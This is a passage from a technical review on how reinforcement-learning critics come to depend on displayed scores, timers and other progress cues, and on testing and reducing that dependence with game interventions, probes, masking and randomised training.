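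Naderi and colleagues compared these outputs with the ordering they expected from their knowledge of the game. This can show that the critic responds in a sensible direction, but not that the response is the right size. For example, a late-game inventory usually lowered the output. The accuracy of that lower output depends partly on whether the edited game still counts the pickaxe achievement as uncollected, since the agent could then still earn that reward.

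For the comparison with returns, let s be the rest of the situation, c the original cue and c′ the altered one. If G is the average return over repeated runs, then

change in output = V(s, c′) − V(s, c)

change in return = G(s, c′) − G(s, c)

mismatch = change in output − change in return

Subtracting the changes removes any error present before the alteration, so the observer should also report the full error after it, V(s, c′) − G(s, c′), because that is what matters to someone reading the value.

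Witty and colleagues used this full error in their Amidar experiments, which altered enemies, paths and starting positions but not the score. They point out that it is more informative than reward alone, because a low reward may only mean that the altered situation is hard, and an accurate critic should output a low value there. They also trained new agents on the altered versions to measure how much reward was available.

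The return must use the same discount factor and reward scale as training. The Amidar agents, for instance, received a reward of 1 for any increase in the score, so their value readings shouldn't be compared with a return computed from the game's points. The runs must also be long enough to include nearly all the discounted reward.

Random variation can hide a mismatch or create a false one. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.5. Using the same random seeds for every cue value reduces the noise but may not remove it. Zhang and An matched both the environment and the policy's randomness across conditions, but two runs of one condition still differed by 8 out of 50.

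### An invented example

In two invented games, an agent collects a gem worth 1 point every five steps. There is no discounting, and a timer counts down from 100. In Deadline, new gems keep appearing and the game ends when the timer reaches zero. In Trail, there are 20 gems along a path and the game ends after the agent collects the last one, so the timer has no effect.

Each game has its own critic. Both agents always take 100 steps, so both critics can learn the same rule:

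V = timer/5

The observer pauses each game when the timer shows 50, changes the timer, and lets the agent continue. In Deadline, this changes how long the game lasts, but in Trail, ten gems remain whatever the timer shows.

| Timer set to | Output of either critic | Return in Deadline | Return in Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Changing the timer from 50 to 80 raises both critics' outputs by 6. In Deadline, the return also rises by 6, so the mismatch is zero and the critic passes. In Trail, the return doesn't change, so the mismatch is 6 and the critic fails. The first three steps of the procedure give the same results for both critics, and only the returns distinguish them.

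A critic that ignored the timer and always output 10 at this point would pass in Trail but fail in Deadline. The test is therefore not meant to check whether a critic ignores the cue.

The altered timer may also affect how the agent plays. Suppose the Trail agent stops after four more gems whenever the timer shows 20. The critic's output of 4 would then be accurate, since value depends on the agent's actual policy, but it would be poor evidence about how many gems remain. The observer can separate the two effects by altering the timer only in the critic's input. The agent would then collect all ten gems, which would reveal the critic's error. If the actor and critic share a network, this test requires running the network twice, once with each version of the frame.

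A hidden time limit can't be tested by changing the input, because the input doesn't include it. The observer can instead remove the limit, let the agent continue, and compare the return with the value function's output. In the earlier task with a constant reward of 1, the bootstrapped critic predicted a value of 50.3, while the discounted return without a limit would approach 100.

### Changing the game's state or its pixels

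Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention on a game's image. The examples here apply their categories to a displayed score.

| Kind | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The pixels, but not the game's state | Blur the score |
| Semantics-preserving | The game's state and pixels, but not the features that should stay fixed | Change the stored score in a game where nothing else depends on it |
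| Fat-hand | The game's state and pixels, including features that should stay fixed | Load a later save to get a higher score, which also moves the player and removes rewards |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causation, where it describes a clumsy intervention that alters more than the experimenter intended.

Changing the game's state is usually cleaner than painting over pixels. The game then draws the new score itself, so the digits have their normal shape and position and remain in later frames. A blurred or blank patch may look unlike anything in training, and Atrey and colleagues warn that a network's output may not be meaningful for such images. The edited game can also continue from the altered state, so the tester can measure the return.

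If an agent receives several frames at once, editing the score can still make it jump unnaturally between those frames, as in the Amidar score experiment. Changing the score a few frames earlier and replaying the same actions avoids this, because every frame the agent receives then shows the new score.

Even changing a single stored number can be a fat-hand intervention. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so changing the stored score also changes how much play remains, and a critic should respond to that difference. If the planned change affects only what the screen shows, the observer should leave the stored score alone and draw different digits. This is technically a distortion, but it matches the expected deployment. The same critic could pass when the stored score changes and fail when only the digits change.

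### Networks with memory

A recurrent network's output depends on its memory as well as the current frame. If the agent's memory holds a count of 40 steps and the observer sets the visible timer to 10, a small change in the critic's output could mean either that the output doesn't depend on time or that it depends on the count in memory instead of the display.

The observer therefore needs to test the display and the memory separately and together. To change both at once, the observer can replay the episode from the beginning with an altered timer, so that the memory forms in response to it. Replacing the whole memory with one from another time step is less precise, because the memory may also contain what the agent has seen.

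Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which can retain earlier ones in memory. To keep one trial from affecting the next, a tester can save the game state and the network's memory at the pause, then restore both before each new cue value.

Zhang and An tested robot policies whose memories consist of stored frames by comparing pauses that enter the memory with pauses hidden from it. The same comparison could test a critic. If a pause leaves the remaining rewards unchanged, the critic's output should be the same before and after it. If the output changes only when the pause enters the memory, that would show that the memory carries the cue.

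### Saliency maps can suggest what to test

A saliency map can highlight a score or timer, but researchers have often treated such maps as explanations. Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers that cited saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

One of the three used more saliency maps from other runs of the game. The other two changed the input. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, researchers suspected that an agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside its usual route. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated the moves it had made in training.

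As an agent playing the racing game Enduro came close to overtaking the required number of cars, saliency moved from the cars to a counter showing how many remained. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the agent "celebrates in advance", but they did not test whether the critic's output depended on the counter. An observer could make the claim testable by predicting how that output should change if the counter showed a different number while the road stayed the same.

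Atrey and colleagues recommend making claims that an experiment can contradict. A claim should name the salient features, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and the behaviour that should result. They applied this to Breakout, where high saliency around a gap in the bricks had suggested that agents learned to aim at tunnels. When they mirrored the wall so that the gap was on the other side, the saliency around it changed, so the original pattern depended on the gap's location, not just its presence.

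### Probes and unused information

Probes can also find candidates, particularly inside a network's memory. But a probe may be able to decode the time even if the critic doesn't use it. Reveron-Fonseca's step-number probe partly worked even on an untrained network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies the disconnect between a probe and the network it examines as a main limitation of the method. The probe is a separate model, so its accuracy measures what information is available, not what the network does with it.

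*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a probe can decode information from activity that has no effect on a network's output when patched. The paper compares probes with activation patching in an image network trained to count objects. Activation patching copies part of a network's internal activity from one input to another and checks whether the output changes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the activity at an object's location with over 90% accuracy, but patching that activity had no effect on the network's answer.

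In the middle layers, by contrast, probes recovered the count poorly, but patching could change the answer. For example, Huang and Chang took an object that appeared in both a one-object image and a two-object image. Copying its activity from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. So a weak probe result is not enough to dismiss a cue either.

Removing the decoded information is a more direct test. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduces this approach for language models and finds that high probe accuracy does not mean that a model uses the information for its main task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the removal as a projection. If h is the network's internal activity and w is the direction in which a linear probe reads the time, the edited activity is

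h̃ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w

To test a critic, the observer would pass h̃ through the rest of the network and measure how much the value output changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two checks on this kind of experiment. Removing the same amount of random information should reduce performance less than removing the target information, and putting the target information back should nearly restore the original performance.

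*Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts removal with patching, which tests whether the information found by the probe is enough to produce the behaviour. An observer could insert the time information from step 10 at step 40 and check whether the output moves towards its usual value at step 10. Even a clear result would show only that the critic uses time. Using time might be correct, so the comparison with returns is still necessary.

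### Tools for altering games

The standard software for running Atari games offers little control over what happens inside them. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rebuilds Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that an experimenter can pause a game at any point, export and edit its state, and resume play. Agents trained on the rebuilt games performed similarly to agents trained on the originals.

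Tosch and colleagues used Toybox to test whether a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, so that hitting that brick would complete a tunnel. The agent cleared a central column quickly and a few nearby bricks a little more slowly, but took about equally long to hit most of the others. It seemed to send the ball to habitual locations, however the bricks were arranged.

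Tosch and colleagues' Amidar tests show how a game can undo an intervention. Enemies in the original game appear to follow a timetable that gives their position at each step, so if an experimenter moves an enemy, it jumps to its next scheduled position. The researchers therefore gave the enemies new rules that depended on each enemy's current location. The timetable also makes elapsed time a legitimate cue in the original game, because it helps predict where the enemies will be.

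*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original games but overwrites parts of their memory while they run. The first release contained 50 variations of 16 games. Some edits fail. Pong, for example, stores the position of the opponent's paddle in two places, and the game immediately overwrites any change to one of them. An observer should confirm that an edit has lasted before concluding that it has no effect on a critic's value.

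### Agents that fail in simpler games

One HackAtari variation tests whether agents rely on a shortcut in Pong. The opponent normally follows the ball, so an agent can often find the right height by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. This should make the game easier.

Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents and human players who had practised only on the original game. They trained other PPO agents against the lazy opponent from the start. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

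| Player | Original Pong | Lazy opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the original game | 16.0 | −12.6 | −28.6 |
| PPO trained against the lazy opponent | Not reported | 18.1 | Not reported |
| Humans | −13.7 | −12.2 | +1.5 |

The agents trained on the original game went from winning easily to losing heavily, while human scores barely changed. Agents trained against the lazy opponent won easily, so the altered game was not too hard to learn.

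Some Pong agents depended on the opponent's position to find the ball, but importance maps did not show this dependence. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as though the agents understood the game.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports the same pattern across several training algorithms and network designs. The agents' performance dropped sharply on simpler versions of the games they had trained on, while human players' performance did not. The researchers take these drops as evidence that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

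A low score doesn't always indicate a shortcut. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemies and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, PPO's score fell from 1,838 to 0, while the human average rose from 2,344 to 12,200. But PPO agents trained on the safer version also scored 0. The agents may never have learned to reach the end of the level, where they could earn points without fighting enemies.

To apply the full procedure to a Pong critic, an observer would record the critic's output just after the opponent stops moving, then compare it with the points the agent goes on to win or lose. If the output stayed close to its usual level while the agent lost, it would be too high. If it dropped to match the return, the critic would have accurately predicted the return of an agent that plays badly.

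## What makes value readings depend less on these cues?

If a critic depends on a score or clock that will mislead it at deployment, researchers can remove the cue, break its link with reward, filter the network's input or supply the cue as a separate input. These remedies can make the critic less accurate, because a score or clock may carry information the critic can't get elsewhere.

### Blanking the score

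Researchers who learn rewards for Atari games from human judgements have hidden the score since at least 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 2017) used people's choices between pairs of short clips to train a network to predict reward. The network could have inferred the reward from the displayed score, so they painted over the score in all seven games.

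Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) hid more of the display in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward function from recorded games ranked from worst to best, and they were concerned that the network would rely only on the score, for example on how many digits it had.

| Work | Hidden in every game | Also hidden in particular games |
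|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Score | Enemy ship count (Beam Rider), speedometer (Enduro) |
| Brown and colleagues | Score and lives | Sector number and enemies left (Beam Rider), position in the race (Enduro), divers and oxygen (Seaquest), power and inventory (Hero) |

Some of these displays matter to the game. A Seaquest submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, so a critic without the oxygen meter in its input may give the same value to a full tank and a nearly empty one.

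Christiano and colleagues also hid the ends of episodes, because an episode that stops when the agent dies reveals something about the task. The Atari games still restarted, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended. Hiding the ends removes a cue, but it also extends the critic's forecast into the next game.

Hiding the score from a reward network doesn't necessarily hide it from the critic. Brown and colleagues describe masking frames when learning and predicting rewards, as does *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023). An agent trained on the learned reward has its own critic, which can still use the score if the agent's frames show it.

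Standard image processing may not remove the score either. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata report in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) that reducing frames to 84 × 84 pixels removes the score in most games. But Michaud and colleagues used frames of that size, and their Seaquest reward network still relied on the score. The results may differ because some software crops the frame to the playing area while other software shrinks the whole screen. It is safer to inspect the frames that the network receives.

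### Other features still track progress

With the score and lives hidden, T-REX's reward functions still responded to signs of progress. In Breakout, the predicted reward was highest for a frame with many bricks missing and lowest for one with none missing. In Space Invaders, it was highest for a screen with no aliens left and lowest for the start of a game. These are reasonable cues, but in Pong the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

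The training procedure encourages this. Brown and colleagues compare a clip from a better game with a clip from a worse game that starts at the same point or earlier, partly so that the learned reward will rise as the game progresses.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) shows how badly this can distort a predicted return. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns many plausible reward functions from 12 ranked games, again with the score and lives hidden. It then predicts a policy's return by adding up the learned rewards over whole games, which gives a quantity similar to what a trained critic would estimate. The table shows the results for Beam Rider, including those for a policy that never does anything.

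| Policy | Average predicted return | Actual score | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (least trained) | 17.1 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D (most trained) | 57.6 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle policy's predicted reward per step was only about a nineteenth of policy D's, but its games lasted 34 times longer. Among the trained policies, longer games also had higher scores, so the error became obvious only when the researchers tested a policy that broke this pattern.

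The learned reward did not depend on episode length alone. In four human games of exactly 1,000 steps each, it ranked the games in the same order as their true scores. In one game, the player moved and fired while trying not to hit any enemies, and the learned reward correctly ranked that game below two sincere attempts.

Bayesian REX may also have made time easier to use, because one of the tasks that trained its internal features was predicting how many steps separated two frames. The researchers included this task so that the features would represent long-term progress.

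### Breaking the link with reward

Researchers can leave a cue visible and add training examples in which it no longer predicts reward. The Bayesian REX researchers tried this in Breakout, where an idle policy that never released the ball had a predicted return of 41.2, while the best of four partly trained policies had 13.9. They added one game from the idle policy, ranked below the original 12 games, and one from a strong policy, ranked above them. Both policies played very long games, so length no longer indicated quality. The idle policy's predicted return fell to −5.0, and that of the best partly trained policy rose to 26.3.

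Two examples were enough to correct the ranking, but they came from the same policies used in the test. A policy that prolonged the game in another way without scoring might still have received a high prediction.

Randomising the starting score applies the same idea to a critic. In the earlier ten-level game, worth 10 points per level, the score and the level predict the remaining return equally well. Suppose training adds a random starting score (0, 10, 20, ..., 90) to the display without changing the points still available. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error at the start of a level, assuming all levels and starting scores are equally common.

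| Critic's rule | Error with no starting score | Error with random starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minus the displayed score | 0 | 53.4 |
| Best rule that uses only the display | 0 | 20.3 |
| 10 points for each level left | 0 | 0 |

The best rule that uses only the display is now 100 minus half the displayed score, so a small range of starting scores weakens the link between displayed score and value without removing it. Counting the levels left is the only rule in the table with no error, so the network can reduce its error by learning it.

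Random time limits can make elapsed time uninformative. If every step has a 1% chance of ending the episode, the expected number of steps left is the same however long the episode has lasted. In the task with a constant reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value is then 50.3 at every step. Bootstrapping gave the same flat estimate with a hidden limit of 100 steps, but there it was wrong for most of the episode. Random limits also make episode lengths very uneven, with about 10% of episodes ending within 10 steps and 5% lasting more than 300. If the deployed task doesn't have these random endings, training should still bootstrap past them.

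Starting episodes from varied states separates elapsed time from location, but small variations may do little. The usual Atari set-up, which Christiano and colleagues used, starts each game with 0 to 30 idle actions. In a game lasting thousands of steps, this hardly changes the relationship between time and progress.

### When randomising makes the critic less accurate

Randomising a cue costs nothing if the critic can get the same information elsewhere, as it can from the level in the ten-level game. Otherwise, the critic has to average over situations that now look identical. The lowest mean squared error it can reach is

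E[Var(G | what the critic sees)]

which is the average variance in return among situations that look the same to the critic.

Breakout is an extreme example. When one brick remains, only the score shows whether another full screen will follow. If the displayed score is random and another screen follows half the time, the critic's best estimate of the later points is half a screen's worth (ignoring discounting). That estimate is always off by half a screen's worth, and more training can't reduce the error.

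Value error may rise after randomising these cues because the critic has lost useful information, or because it has stopped memorising a link between the cues and returns that would have failed at deployment. Comparing its predictions with returns under deployment conditions can distinguish these cases.

### Showing the network only objects

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) hide the background and keep only the objects that a detector finds. Their object masks preserve each object's appearance, while their binary masks replace every object with a plain rectangle. Two other versions mark each object's type, one with a shade and the other by putting each type in a separate image called a plane.

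They trained PPO agents on the original games and tested them on altered ones, including the lazy-opponent version of Pong described earlier. All the agents below scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong.

| Input | Pong, lazy opponent | River Raid, original | River Raid, new colours | River Raid, straight river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | −4.4 | 7,849 | 393 | 6,689 |
| Object masks | 20.0 | 7,939 | 7,674 | 2,904 |
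| Binary masks | 11.3 | 8,077 | 8,179 | 2,705 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 7,954 | 7,995 | 2,932 |

The masks helped greatly when only the colours changed. They also helped against the lazy opponent, even though its paddle was still visible. But they made agents more vulnerable to a new river layout. Straightening the river cut the scores of agents that saw masks by 63% to 67%, compared with 15% for agents that saw ordinary frames. The masks remove the riverbanks, so these agents presumably relied more on memorising the river's usual course.

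The training also included random noise, with a 25% chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. The agents with ordinary frames still lost to the lazy opponent. This noise disrupts exact timing, but the opponent's paddle remains a good guide to the ball's height.

Blüml and colleagues don't say whether the masks removed displayed scores or timers, and they measured game scores, not value predictions. If the detector treats the score as an object, an object mask would leave the digits readable. A binary mask would hide them, but its rectangle might widen when the score gains a digit. The masks also keep objects that show progress, such as the remaining bricks in Breakout.

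### Learning which inputs to ignore

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, let training choose what to hide. Their method applies to agents that receive a list of numbers instead of an image. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a learned weight between 0 and 1:

masked input = σ(φᵢ) × xᵢ

where φᵢ is a trainable number and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts it to a weight. The weights don't change from one observation to the next.

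In one experiment, each of 12 simulated control tasks had 40 irrelevant inputs, half of them random noise and half dependent only on the agent's latest action. On average, agents with the mask learned faster than those without it and came closer to matching agents that never received the irrelevant inputs. In a separate toy task with 20 irrelevant inputs, the mask also reduced the error in value estimates for most of the 20 states tested.

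None of the added inputs was a score or timer, and the method would probably keep either if it predicted return. In Senapati and Hanna's analysis of a simple linear model, training moves an input's overall influence towards the amount that best predicts the target, which is zero for pure noise but not for a timer that tracks reward. The mask cannot detect in advance that this relationship will fail.

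A low weight also doesn't guarantee that the network ignores an input. If the mask multiplies a timer by 0.05, the next layer can restore its influence by multiplying it by 20. An observer who needs to exclude the timer should set it to a constant during both training and use.

### Supplying the clock separately

Giving the critic a separate time input lets an observer control for the critic's dependence on time, but doesn't reduce that dependence. The critic outputs V(s, k), where s is the scene and k is the number of steps left, so the observer can compare scenes at the same k.

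Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in scene A and 2 per step in scene B, without discounting. It reaches A with 80 steps left and B with 20 left.

| Scene | Reading at the actual time | Reading with the clock set to 50 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 100 |

The original readings correctly show that the agent can expect more points when it is in A. The adjusted readings show that B is the better place for the same amount of time. The original readings are the ones to use for finding out what the agent is about to receive, and the adjusted ones for finding out how the critic rates the scene.

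The adjusted reading is reliable only if training included scenes like B with about 50 steps left. Otherwise, the critic has to extrapolate. Varying the starting states and time limits makes training cover more combinations of scene and remaining time. It also makes the critic less likely to infer the time from the scenery, since doing so would make changing the clock less effective.

An observer can handle a score the same way, by blanking the digits on the screen and supplying the number as a separate input.

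### Critics that know more than the policy

Critics often receive information that the policy doesn't. During training, a simulator can give the critic the exact position of every object. The finished agent doesn't need its critic, so only the policy has to work from a camera. Better value estimates make the policy's training signal less noisy. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as widely used for robots trained in simulation.

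In their experiment, a drone learns to catch another drone within 10 seconds. The policy receives camera images and its own previous action, and has a memory. The critic receives 64 numbers, including the state of both drones and a label for the evader's flight pattern. The critic can therefore predict a likely capture while the evader is hidden behind a wall and the policy cannot determine where it is.

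Such a reading is poor evidence of what the policy could expect from its own information. Suppose that, given everything the pursuer has seen, the evader is equally likely to be behind the left or right side of the wall. If the critic outputs 0.9 for one side and 0.3 for the other, the expected value given the pursuer's information is 0.6. In general,

V(h) = E[V(s, h) | h]

where h is the history of the policy's observations and actions, and s is the true state. An observer rarely knows the probabilities needed for this average. But a second network that receives only the policy's inputs could learn to predict the privileged critic's output, which would approximate it.

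If the policy has a memory, the true state alone may also give the critic too little information. Two pursuers in identical positions may turn in different directions because they last saw the evader in different places. Louette and colleagues therefore also give the critic the policy's memory, without letting the critic's training change it. They prove that, with exact values, this is equivalent to giving the critic the full history and state.

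Over 20 runs per version, this critic trained policies at least as good as those from a critic with its own memory, and trained them faster. It was only slightly better than a state-only critic when there was a wall, and about equal without one. A critic that received the state, the current image and the previous action failed in both settings. Louette and colleagues attribute this to its lack of memory, but the state-only critic also had no memory and trained successfully. The extra inputs may have made learning harder for some other reason.

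Access to the policy's memory can also give the critic a hidden clock. The privileged inputs that Louette and colleagues list do not include the time left, so a step count in the memory could be useful to the critic in a 10-second chase. However, the memory is a separate input, so an observer can change it while holding the physical state fixed.

### Matching the remedy to the purpose

| Purpose | What to do | Main risk |
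|---|---|---|
| Better play | Give the critic any information that improves training, but keep misleading cues away from the policy | The readings may reflect facts that the policy can't detect |
| Accurate values | Keep cues that will still predict return at deployment, and randomise or remove those that won't | Error rises if nothing else carries the same information |
| Interpretable values | Supply the clock and score as separate inputs, vary them in training and hold them fixed when comparing scenes | Other features may still reveal progress |

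Different critics can serve the three purposes. After training, researchers can freeze the policy and train a new critic on its games, choosing inputs that make the readings easier to interpret. This takes extra computation but doesn't affect how the agent plays.
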